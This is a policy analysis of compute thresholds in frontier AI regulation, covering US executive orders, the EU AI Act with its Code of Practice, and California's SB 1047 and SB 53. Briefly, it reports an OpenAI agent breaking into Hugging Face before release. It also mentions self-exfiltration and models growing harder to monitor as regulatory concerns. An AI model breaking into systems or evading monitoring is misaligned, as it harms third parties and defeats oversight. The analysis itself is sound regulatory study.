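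Public information about the framework's contents comes mostly from people who were briefed on it. Axios's *Scoop* (2026) cites sources who said that a covered model is a closed one, whose weights the developer keeps private, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. They said the document does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Open models, whose weights anyone can download, fall outside the framework regardless of their capabilities. While the government reviews a model, the developer would limit employees' access to it, store it in a high-security environment and log who uses it.

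These restrictions resemble the precautionary security measures that Heim and Koessler would allow a compute threshold to trigger. But they apply only by agreement and during the review period, after most of the time in which a thief could steal the model has passed.

Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported worries that the secrecy might keep companies left out of the briefings from volunteering, because they knew too little about what they would be joining. By September, more than 25 organisations from the left and the right had asked the White House to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) relayed their argument that keeping the framework secret entrenches the biggest laboratories, while smaller and open-source developers work without knowing what it contains. The White House had still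 not published it on 10 September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about threats mount*.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the records. In mid-September, the government produced 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly", according to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). The two sides then agreed to narrow the request to the most important documents, but on 30 October the government refused to release them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's list of the withheld records, which total 60 pages and include a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" dated 31 July. The government cited exemptions that protect, among other things, classified information and internal deliberations.

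Meanwhile the administration added another voluntary agreement. On 30 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", promising independent audits and stronger internal controls. Trump called it "morally binding". According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, nobody had announced a way to enforce it.

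### Comparing the triggers

| | 2023 order | 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training compute or cluster size | Score on classified cyber benchmarks |
| What developers must do | Report plans, security measures and test results | Nothing; they may offer access for up to 30 days |
| Who chooses the safeguards | The developer | The developer |
| If the trigger catches a harmless model | Paperwork | Possible delay and limits on staff access |
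| If the trigger misses a dangerous model | No report until Commerce changes the threshold | No review under the framework |

A developer could work out whether the 2023 order applied to it before training began. Under the 2026 order, it needs a model that can be tested and has to learn the result from the government. The order lets developers ask about models still in development, but officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit versions as close to public release as possible. Testing later is more accurate, because tests of early versions understate the released model's capabilities, but it leaves less time to act on the result.

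Late testing also misses harm that a model does while it is still inside the company. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios *Scoop* (2026) later described the breach as exposing a gap in the framework, which had no process for companies to publicly report incidents that models cause before release. A compute-based reporting duty would not have prevented the break-in either, but it could have given the government information about what was in training and how the company was securing it.

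The 2026 trigger has the advantage that hacking ability is much more closely tied to the danger than the number of operations is. A model that is very good at hacking is still covered if its developer finds a way to train it with less compute, and a harmless model isn't covered just because its training used 10^26 operations. If the tests are good, the 2026 trigger should therefore miss fewer dangerous models and cover fewer harmless ones, at least for cyberattacks.

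But outsiders can't tell whether the tests are good. They can only roughly estimate a model's training compute, but the 10^26 threshold is public, so they can argue that it is too high or too low. When the threshold is classified, a researcher who suspects that the NSA has missed a dangerous model has no published standard to criticize. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no independent expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards, while the agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and take no money from the developers.

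Some secrecy is reasonable, because a developer could train a model on published test questions or tune it to score just under the threshold, and questions about real software flaws might help attackers. These reasons don't explain why the procedure should also be secret. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, said in The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but "no good reason to hide how the program works".

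The larger weakness of the 2026 order is that the government can test only the models that developers volunteer. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, reported in August that the agency's deputy director would not name the companies taking part. A compute threshold could determine which models are tested, as in Heim and Koessler's scheme. The 2023 order had such a threshold but attached no consequence to the tests. Combining the two orders would still leave open what a developer must do after a bad result, which an executive order can hardly settle without new powers from Congress. Several federal bills of 2026 address this problem.

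## The EU AI Act: a presumption of risk at 10^25 operations

The European Union's AI Act can make a developer fix a dangerous model, which neither American order could do. The Act is a statute that entered into force in August 2024, and its rules for large models have applied since 2 August 2025. The strictest of those rules are presumed to apply to a developer whose model crosses 10^25 operations, but the developer may try to rebut that presumption.

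### Which models the Act presumes to be risky

Chapter V of the Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Its duties apply to the provider, meaning the company that develops such a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. A company in California or Hangzhou is also a provider if it offers its model in the EU.

The Act's definition of "general-purpose" contains no number, so the European Commission supplied one in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The guidelines also contain the formulas for counting compute. All providers of general-purpose models must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training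 data. Most must also write technical documentation, but providers of many open-source models are exempt.

A model can exceed this lower threshold without being general-purpose. The Commission gives the example of a model that took 10^24 operations to train but can only transcribe speech. A model that only predicts the weather isn't general-purpose either. By the same reasoning, a model that only designs toxic molecules presumably falls outside Chapter V, however much compute its developer used. Unlike Biden's order, the AI Act has no special threshold for biological models.

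Article 51 then classifies some models as "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A systemic risk is specific to the most capable models and has a significant impact on the EU market, for example through harm to public health or security that can spread widely. A model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act treats compute only as evidence of such capabilities, and presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has them.

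The presumption puts the burden of proof on the provider rather than the Commission. To rebut it, the provider of a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations has to show that the model isn't among the best in the world.

The Commission interprets "most advanced" relative to the models of the day, so the capability test becomes harder to meet as the frontier advances. The compute threshold stays at 10^25 until someone changes it. Article 51 requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary, for instance because algorithms have improved. The Commission can do this through a delegated act, which is secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects.

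### Counting up to the threshold

A provider has to estimate its total before the main training run starts. The general rule is to count all the computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. Suppose a company plans the following work:

| Work | Operations | Counts towards the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training a model with 100 billion parameters on 14 trillion tokens | 8.4 × 10^24 | Yes |
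| Generating 2 trillion tokens of private synthetic data with an existing model of 300 billion parameters | 1.2 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 1.0 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Experiments that fail | 2.0 × 10^24 | No |
| Safety testing | 0.3 × 10^24 | No |

The first figure comes from the formula 6 × P × D. The second counts only the two operations per parameter that a prediction takes. The counted work totals 1.06 × 10^25 operations, just above the threshold. Pre-training alone, which is all Heim and Koessler would count, stays below it.

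The permitted error of 30 percent makes such cases harder to decide. A company that estimated 9 × 10^24 for the same model would be within the margin, and would not have to notify anyone yet if that was its honest best judgement. It would still have to monitor its compute, even after release, because the Commission treats a provider's later training as part of the same model's lifecycle, so a model can cross the threshold months after it goes on sale.

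The compute used to generate synthetic data doesn't count if anyone can download the data, since a company may be unable to tell it apart from other public text. A company that merges existing models or starts from their weights has to include the compute that went into those models.

Companies often modify models that somebody else built. The Commission treats the modifier as a new provider only if the modification changes the model significantly, and as a rough indicator it uses one third of the original training compute. Meta's largest Llama 3 model took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, a third of which is about 1.3 × 10^25. To use that much, a company would have to train all of the model's parameters on another 5.2 trillion tokens. If it fine-tuned the model on 100 billion tokens, which is a lot for most businesses, it would use:

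6 × (405 × 10^9) × (100 × 10^9) ≈ 2.4 × 10^23 operations

That is less than 1 percent of the original, so Meta would remain the only provider. A company that exceeded one third would have to notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties itself. The Commission admits that few modifications currently reach this level.

The modifier often doesn't know how much compute the original model took and can't estimate it. If the original is a model with systemic risk, the modifier then uses a third of the legal threshold, about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. For an original that took 2 × 10^26 operations, this substitute is 20 times lower, and so stricter, than a third of the actual compute.

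The rule also leaves a gap just below the threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and another trains it further with 2 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, but under the Commission's indicator neither company has to notify, because the first stayed below the threshold and the second used less than a third of the original compute. The indicator isn't binding, though, and the Commission has another way to bring such a model under the rules.

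### Notifying the Commission and rebutting the presumption

Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. For a planned run, the provider usually has to do this around the start of training. The notice gives the compute estimate to two significant figures (1.1 × 10^25 in the example above) and explains how the provider arrived at it.

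With the notice, the provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. For example, a company might train a model for smaller European languages with 1.2 × 10^25 operations in late 2026 and find that it performs far below the leading models. It would submit its benchmark results, or forecasts if training isn't finished, and the Commission strongly advises adding details of the architecture, data and training methods. The Commission would also consider how far the model exceeds the threshold, so a model at 1.2 × 10^25 has a better case than one at 2 × 10^26 with similar scores.

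The company must present evidence "manifestly calling into question" the presumption, and the duties continue while the Commission decides. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end when it informs the company. The company must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially. If the Commission intends to refuse, the company can see a draft of the decision and respond.

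A provider can't rebut the presumption of systemic risk by pointing to its safeguards. The Commission considers a highly capable model with a good filter to still pose systemic risks, and treats the filter as part of how the provider manages them. This seems right, because someone who steals the model's weights can run it without the filter.

The procedure helps when the threshold catches a large but unremarkable model. It is less useful for a model that was at the frontier when its provider notified the Commission but has since become ordinary. The provider makes its case with the notification, and the guidelines describe no later opportunity to do so for models that have merely been surpassed by newer ones.

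### Designation below the threshold

The Commission can also designate a general-purpose model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a panel of independent scientists.

Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, which Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces. They include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, the training compute, what the model can do (including its autonomy and the tools it can use), and how many people and businesses use it. The Act presumes a high impact on the market once a model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A small model could therefore qualify if it performs as well as much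 larger ones or if many European businesses use it.

The duties begin when the Commission informs the provider of its decision. After six months the provider may ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons, and it may ask again six months after a refusal.

Designation can catch a dangerous model that a compute threshold misses, but the Commission or the panel first has to notice the model, and its provider has no duty to notify them. The Commission and the panel have to rely on public benchmarks, user numbers and what they can learn by asking. Designation also can't cover the specialised biological model, because it applies only to general-purpose models.

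### What Article 55 requires

Once the Act classifies a model as having systemic risk, its provider has four main duties:

1. Evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing (red-teaming).
2. Assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including those that come from developing the model.
3. Track serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, without undue delay.
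4. Maintain adequate cybersecurity for the model and the physical infrastructure that holds it.

If a provider's tests show that its model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, the provider has to address the risk, but Article 55 doesn't specify how. The provider might remove virology papers from the training data, train the model to refuse, filter its answers, allow only verified laboratories to use it, or combine these measures. The Commission adds only that the measures should be "effective, adequate, and proportionate".

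The duty to report incidents is more specific. The Commission counts serious cybersecurity breaches as reportable incidents, such as theft of the weights or a model copying itself out of the company's systems.

Vague wording has advantages in a statute about a fast-changing technology, because a list of measures written in 2024 would probably be outdated by now. But a provider can't plan around the word "adequate", and an official can't rely on it to prove that a provider has broken the law.

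### How the Code of Practice fills the gap

In July 2025, the Commission published a voluntary code to show providers how they could comply. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the safety and security measures in a separate chapter, which concerns only what the Commission calls the "small number" of providers whose models have systemic risk. Markus Anderljung, one of the vice-chairs who worked on it, also co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*, the paper that discusses licences, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*.

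Each signatory writes a safety framework that covers a model's whole life and gives it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Before releasing a model, the signatory also writes a report on its risks, tests and safeguards. The signatory sends this report to the AI Office but doesn't need its approval to release the model.

All signatories must consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. They must also look for other risks.

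For each risk, the signatory decides in advance what would be acceptable. It usually defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that its model hasn't reached. A biological tier might cover models that give novices substantial help in producing a known pathogen. The signatory explains why a model at a given tier is safe enough with particular safeguards, and allows a margin for error. A template for such frameworks from METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests AI models, also includes a section for estimating when future models will reach higher tiers.

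The signatory then promises to go ahead with development, release or use only if the risks are acceptable by its own criteria. If they aren't, it has to add safeguards and assess the model again, or hold the model back. These criteria are capability thresholds much like those in companies' earlier safety frameworks, but the company can no longer quietly drop them and has to justify them to a regulator that can fine it.

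The company still decides how much risk to accept, which is the weak point. Koessler and colleagues thought regulators had the better claim to make that decision, and the Code sets no figure above which the AI Office could call a risk too high. Two signatories could test equally capable models, get the same results and reach different conclusions about whether the risk is acceptable. The AI Office would then have to argue that one of the justifications is bad, which is harder than showing that a company exceeded a limit.

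The Code is stricter on security. Each signatory sets a "security goal" that identifies the attackers it intends to keep out, which must include disloyal insiders and outside groups without state backing. This standard roughly matches the third of RAND's five security levels. The Code also lists measures such as multi-factor authentication, encryption of stored weights and background checks on staff with access. A signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective.

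A model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than a model whose weights anyone can download. The exemption makes sense because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model.

### Models that are similarly safe or safer

The Code also reduces the burden for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already gone through the full assessment. Suppose a company has assessed model A and now wants to release model B, a cheaper version. For a given risk, it has to show three things:

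- it foresees no materially different way in which B could cause that harm
- B scores no higher than A on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences
- it knows of no other difference between the models that would increase the risk

Signatories normally have to have independent experts test a model, and the main exemption for a similarly safe model is that they can skip this step, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They are also excused if they can't find a qualified evaluator, which may happen fairly often, since the Commission described the market for such evaluators in 2025 as still developing. Companies also don't have to publish summaries of their frameworks and reports for similarly safe models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

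The rule allows less scrutiny when evidence supports it, but it does not relax the safeguards. Model B gets lighter treatment partly because it keeps whatever protections made Model A acceptable. If the company removed A's filter from B, it could no longer rely on the comparison with A.

The comparison requires enough knowledge of the first model's design and safeguards, so it is much easier for a company that has already assessed a model of its own. A newcomer can rarely learn that much about a rival's model. Unless it can rebut the presumption, it may have to pay for a full outside evaluation of a model plainly weaker than several already on the market.

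### What signing changes

Signing the Code is voluntary, and a company that doesn't sign has the same duties under Article 55 of the Act. Signing changes how a company shows that it has met them. The Commission focuses on whether signatories follow the Code, and it may reduce a signatory's fine because of commitments it has carried out. A company that doesn't sign has to explain its own methods, for instance by comparing them with the Code point by point, and can expect more requests for information and for access to its models.

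Signing the Code doesn't give a company the full legal protection that harmonised standards would, so a signatory that follows it faithfully could still, in theory, lose in court. Harmonised standards are official technical standards, and a provider that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the Commission had not yet asked anyone to write such standards for general-purpose models.

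OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were among the companies that signed the Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported. Meta argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

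The Commission can also approve the Code through an implementing act, which would give it general validity across the EU. Refusing to sign would then be a much less effective way to avoid the Code's requirements.

### Whether the threshold triggers scrutiny or safeguards

The answer is both, though the two work differently. The duties divide as follows:

| Duty | Does it depend on what tests show? | Who chooses the measures? |
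|---|---|---|
| Notify the Commission | No | The Commission |
| Evaluate the model and assess its risks | No | The provider, using state-of-the-art methods |
| Report serious incidents | No | The Commission and the Code, largely |
| Mitigate systemic risks | Yes | The provider, though the Commission can intervene |
| Secure the model | Hardly | The provider, with a list in the Code |

Crossing 10^25 operations mainly triggers scrutiny. Providers must also mitigate risks, but how much mitigation a model needs depends on the assessment. If a provider honestly finds that its model can't help with weapons, it doesn't have to install a weapons filter. Heim and Koessler recommend a similar approach, using compute to select the models and evaluations to determine the safeguards.

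Security is the Act's one fixed safeguard and the main exception that Heim and Koessler allow. The Act requires it for every model above the threshold that remains classified as having systemic risk, before anyone knows what the model can do. But it requires only an "adequate" level of security, and the details are in a voluntary code.

These arrangements keep the consequences of misclassifying a model moderate. The provider of a harmless large model has to pay for evaluations and security, perhaps for months, but it can release the model without waiting for permission. A dangerous model below the threshold is exempt from these requirements until the Commission designates it. Because the Act requires more of developers than a reporting law does, missing a dangerous model means losing more protection than it did under Biden's order, which makes the power to designate more important.

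### Enforcement in late 2026

For the first year, the duties applied but the Commission had no power to enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, test models and impose fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can tell the provider to mitigate the risk. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025, such as Llama 3, have until August 2027 to comply.

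The EU amended the Act in 2026, mainly to postpone rules for other kinds of AI systems. The amendment did not change the systemic-risk duties, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*. The European Commission's *Article 51*, a copy of the official text as of 27 July 2026, still sets the compute threshold at 10^25 operations.

There is no reliable public count of the models that providers have notified to the Commission, although Article 52 requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets (European Commission's *Article 52*). Epoch AI had identified over 30 models above 10^25 operations by mid-2025, which gives a rough idea of the scale, but some of them may not be on sale in Europe.

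The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In September, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a Commission spokesman said AI companies should "get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before.

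The Hugging Face case also raised doubt about when the duties begin. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) relays a New York Times report that it was unclear whether the Act covered the breach, because the Act generally exempts testing done before a model's release. The exemption comes from the definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. Under the Commission's guidelines, however, the risk duties apply from the start of pre-training.

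One way to reconcile the two is to read the duties as applying during development only to models the provider later sells. A company that keeps its strongest model to itself might then have no duties for that model. The guidelines narrow this gap a little by treating internal use as a release if it is essential to a product or service for others, or if it affects people's rights in the EU. It is doubtful whether that covers a model used only for its developer's own research, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question authoritatively.

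According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), by November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The newsletter also describes an open letter from the same month, in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to enforce the rules in full.

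The letter's signatories object that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and they want the EU to be able to check compute figures and test results. Those checks would require staff, and the AI Office's safety unit has only about 40 people, according to the New York Times report. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation from Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the letter, that the EU have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

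## California's SB 1047 and SB 53: required safeguards, then required disclosure

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote two frontier AI bills with the same threshold of 10^26 operations. SB 1047, from 2024, would have required developers above the threshold to take safety measures and to defend them in court if the state thought they were too weak. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Exactly a year later, he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish the safety measures they have chosen and to follow them.

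### What SB 1047 required

The legislature passed SB 1047 in late August 2024, by 48 votes to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a newly trained model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and that computation cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices.

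The cost test would have mattered from the start. Harned, in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, cites a price range of $70 million to $100 million for 10^26 operations from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. At the lower price, $100 million buys:

10^26 × (100 ÷ 70) ≈ 1.4 × 10^26 operations

A model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations would then have escaped the bill. If the price of computation had halved, the effective threshold would have doubled to about 2.9 × 10^26. The cost test would therefore have kept the bill focused on very expensive models as chips got cheaper, but it would also have exempted any dangerous model built for less.

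Before it started training a covered model, a developer had to:

1. protect the model against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers
2. be able to shut down the training run, the model and any derivatives under its control
3. write a safety and security protocol, follow it, and publish a redacted copy
4. take reasonable care to adopt any other appropriate measures against "critical harm"

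Critical harm meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a catastrophe of similar severity. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from crimes that a model commits with little human oversight.

Before releasing the model or using it for anything except training and evaluation, the developer also had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It had to take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place, and it could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year.

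SB 1047 would have required every covered developer to be able to shut its model down, whatever the tests showed, but it did not prescribe a filter or any other particular protection against misuse. "Reasonable care" is the standard of ordinary negligence law. The developer would have chosen its own safeguards, and if the state's Attorney General thought them inadequate, a court would have decided. The court would have had to consider how good the developer's protocol was, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with the protocols of other companies with similarly powerful models.

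A developer whose violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could face a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute, and up to 30 percent for later violations. If that compute cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would be $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for a later one. The Attorney General could also ask a court for an injunction, for example to stop a release.

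### The exemption for models without hazardous capabilities

Early versions of SB 1047 let developers of harmless large models avoid most of these duties. Foley's *California proposes the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems* describes the original mechanism, which required a developer to determine whether its model qualified for a "positive safety determination". In April 2024, Wiener's bill renamed this a "limited duty exemption" and made it optional, so a developer could skip the determination and accept the full set of duties.

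The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as amended on 16 April, kept its demanding standard. The developer had to be able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability or came close to having one, while allowing a margin for safety and considering how people might modify the model later. A hazardous capability was one that made it significantly easier to create or use mass-casualty weapons, or to cause at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks or autonomous crimes.

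A developer could qualify for the exemption before or after training. Before training, it could qualify if it expected its model to score lower than a suitable comparison model on every relevant benchmark and to have no greater general capability. The comparison model could be one below the threshold that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities, or one that was already exempt. For example, a company training a large model for translation might have qualified this way if it expected mediocre results at everything else. After training, a developer could qualify by testing the finished model according to its own safety protocol.

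In either case the developer certified its conclusion to a new state office, under penalty of perjury, but did not have to wait for approval. An exempt developer did not need the security measures, the shutdown capability or the safety protocol, but it still had to report safety incidents. A developer that made an honest mistake before training could stay within the law if it reported the mistake within 30 days of finishing the run and stopped operating the model until the other requirements were met.

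This is an early example of strict safeguards that a developer can drop once the evidence shows they are unnecessary. This version is risky because the developer decides whether it qualifies for the exemption, and claiming the exemption saves it money. To address this, the bill denied protection to unreasonable claims. A developer could not rely on the exemption if it ignored a risk that NIST or another developer of a comparable model had already identified.

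Powerful models would rarely have qualified for the exemption, because a dangerous ability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model to bring it out. A company that planned to publish a model's weights would have had to rule out abilities that others might add. Few frontier developers could have sworn to this with much confidence, so the exemption would mainly have helped companies whose large models were well behind the best.

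LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists at least five more versions of the bill between June and August, and the one that passed has no such exemption. The final text does not explain the removal, but other changes had made the exemption less necessary. The new cost test excluded some large models that would otherwise have needed the exemption. The central question had also changed from whether a model had a hazardous capability to whether it posed an unreasonable risk, which depends partly on its safeguards. "Reasonable care" requires less of a company whose model can do little harm, so the standard already provided some of the exemption's flexibility.

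Under the final version of SB 1047, a company that spent $150 million training a model would have needed a shutdown capability, a written safety protocol and a yearly audit, even if the model was demonstrably harmless. The bill included no procedure for lifting these requirements.

### The veto and the objection to size

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. According to Longterm Wiki's *SB 1047*, he objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost instead of the risk from their use. He argued that it would miss smaller models in high-risk settings and overregulate large models in harmless ones.

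The first half of the objection is correct, and Harned gives an example. Researchers combined six openly available models, none of them trained with as much as 10^26 operations, and the combination beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on an automated test of chat answers. The bill covered a large model combined with other software, but not a group of small models. The test shows that a set of small models can perform like a bigger one, though not that such a group could help with a weapon.

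Critics also argued that the bill might become obsolete unless officials could add other metrics (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The final text partly addressed this concern. A state agency would have updated the compute threshold every year from 2027, but the $100 million cost test would have changed only with inflation. Even if the agency had lowered the threshold to 10^24 operations, a dangerous model that cost $20 million would have remained exempt.

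But the veto left both small and large models without duties. If a law misses some dangerous models, the natural remedy is to cover those as well.

The second half of the objection is less persuasive for the harms that the bill addressed. The same general-purpose model can draft emails for one customer and look for software flaws for another, and a thief who steals its weights can use it for anything, so the setting in which a model is used is a poor basis for deciding how well a developer should guard its weights. The objection is stronger against the shutdown capability and the audits, because a company with a harmless model would still have had to comply with those requirements.

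Newsom's later decision to sign SB 53 is perhaps the best evidence of how much the threshold mattered to him. The bill kept SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations but greatly changed the consequences of crossing it, from required safeguards to required disclosure.

### SB 53's two groups of developers

In his veto message, Newsom asked for regulation "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". The Future of Privacy Forum explains that this request led to an expert working group. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the group produced, recommended a "trust but verify" approach. SB 53 followed that approach, though Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that lawmakers weakened the bill after the technology industry lobbied them.

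The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It defines a "large frontier developer" as a developer of such models that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new model or a substantially modified one. The report must include basic information such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company. The developer must also report critical safety incidents, and it must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

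Only large frontier developers have to explain how they manage that risk. Each has to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" on ten topics, including:

- the capability thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk
- the safeguards it applies when a model reaches them
- its use of outside evaluators
- the security of unreleased model weights
- the risks of using its models inside the company

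Under SB 53, a large frontier developer's transparency reports must summarise its risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. As with Biden's order, a company that hasn't made an assessment seems to have nothing to send.

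The revenue test is easy to check from a company's accounts, but it doesn't measure what a model can do. Suppose a start-up has raised billions from investors, has annual revenue of $100 million and trains a model with 10^27 operations. Unless a bigger company controls it, it has to publish the basic facts about the model but doesn't need a framework. If its revenue jumps to $2 billion the next year, it won't need one until the year after. SB 1047 would have covered this company from its first expensive training run.

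SB 53 also has a weaker way to correct its threshold. The Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply and whether outsiders can verify this. But it can only recommend changes to the legislature. Earlier drafts would have let the Attorney General change the definitions directly, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The European Commission can designate a dangerous model that falls below its threshold, but no California official can do so until the legislature acts.

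### Holding developers to their own safeguards

Before SB 53, a safety framework was mostly a voluntary commitment. A large developer in California now breaks the law if it fails to follow its own framework, and the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law thus falls between a reporting duty and a fixed safeguard, because it requires each large developer to have safeguards and follow them but lets the developer decide what they are.

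Requiring disclosure instead of specific safeguards has some advantages. The engineers who test a model know more about it than legislators do, and a company can change its safeguards without waiting for a new statute. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* prefers SB 53 to the "heavy-handed" SB 1047 because it leaves room for experiments while giving the state information about risks as they emerge. It adds that the law's value will depend on how the state carries it out.

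This arrangement gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks. Suppose one company commits in its framework not to release a model that gives novices substantial help with pathogens until its filter blocks 99 percent of test requests. Another commits only to apply whatever safeguards it considers appropriate. Both then release equally capable models with filters that block 90 percent. Although the danger is the same, the first company has broken the law and the second probably hasn't.

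SB 1047 required safety protocols to state their requirements objectively and in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the company had followed them. The protocols also had to specify measures that would amount to reasonable care, so a court could find a protocol too weak even if the company had followed it fully. SB 53 has neither requirement. It lists the topics that a framework must cover but sets no minimum level of safety, and it gives no official the power to reject a framework as inadequate.

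A company can also loosen its framework without permission, though it has to publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change. Only public criticism, the ban on misleading statements and perhaps the fear of later lawsuits keep frameworks strong. These pressures may work fairly well only on a company that depends on its reputation.

SB 53's penalties are small relative to the companies' revenue. For a large developer with revenue just above $500 million, the smallest the law covers in that category, a $1 million penalty is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue, while fines under the AI Act can reach 3 percent. SB 53's enforcement clause provides only for civil penalties, so it gives the Attorney General no explicit power to stop a release.

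| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10^26 operations costing over $100 million | More than 10^26 operations; most duties also require revenue over $500 million |
| Main duties | Reasonable care, security, shutdown capability, protocol and audits | Publish a framework, follow it, and report on models and incidents |
| Who decides whether safeguards suffice | The developer at first, then a court | The developer |
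| Highest penalty | 10 percent of compute cost, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |
| Who changes the compute threshold | A state agency | The legislature |
| A harmless model above the threshold | Needs a shutdown capability and yearly audits | Mostly needs paperwork |

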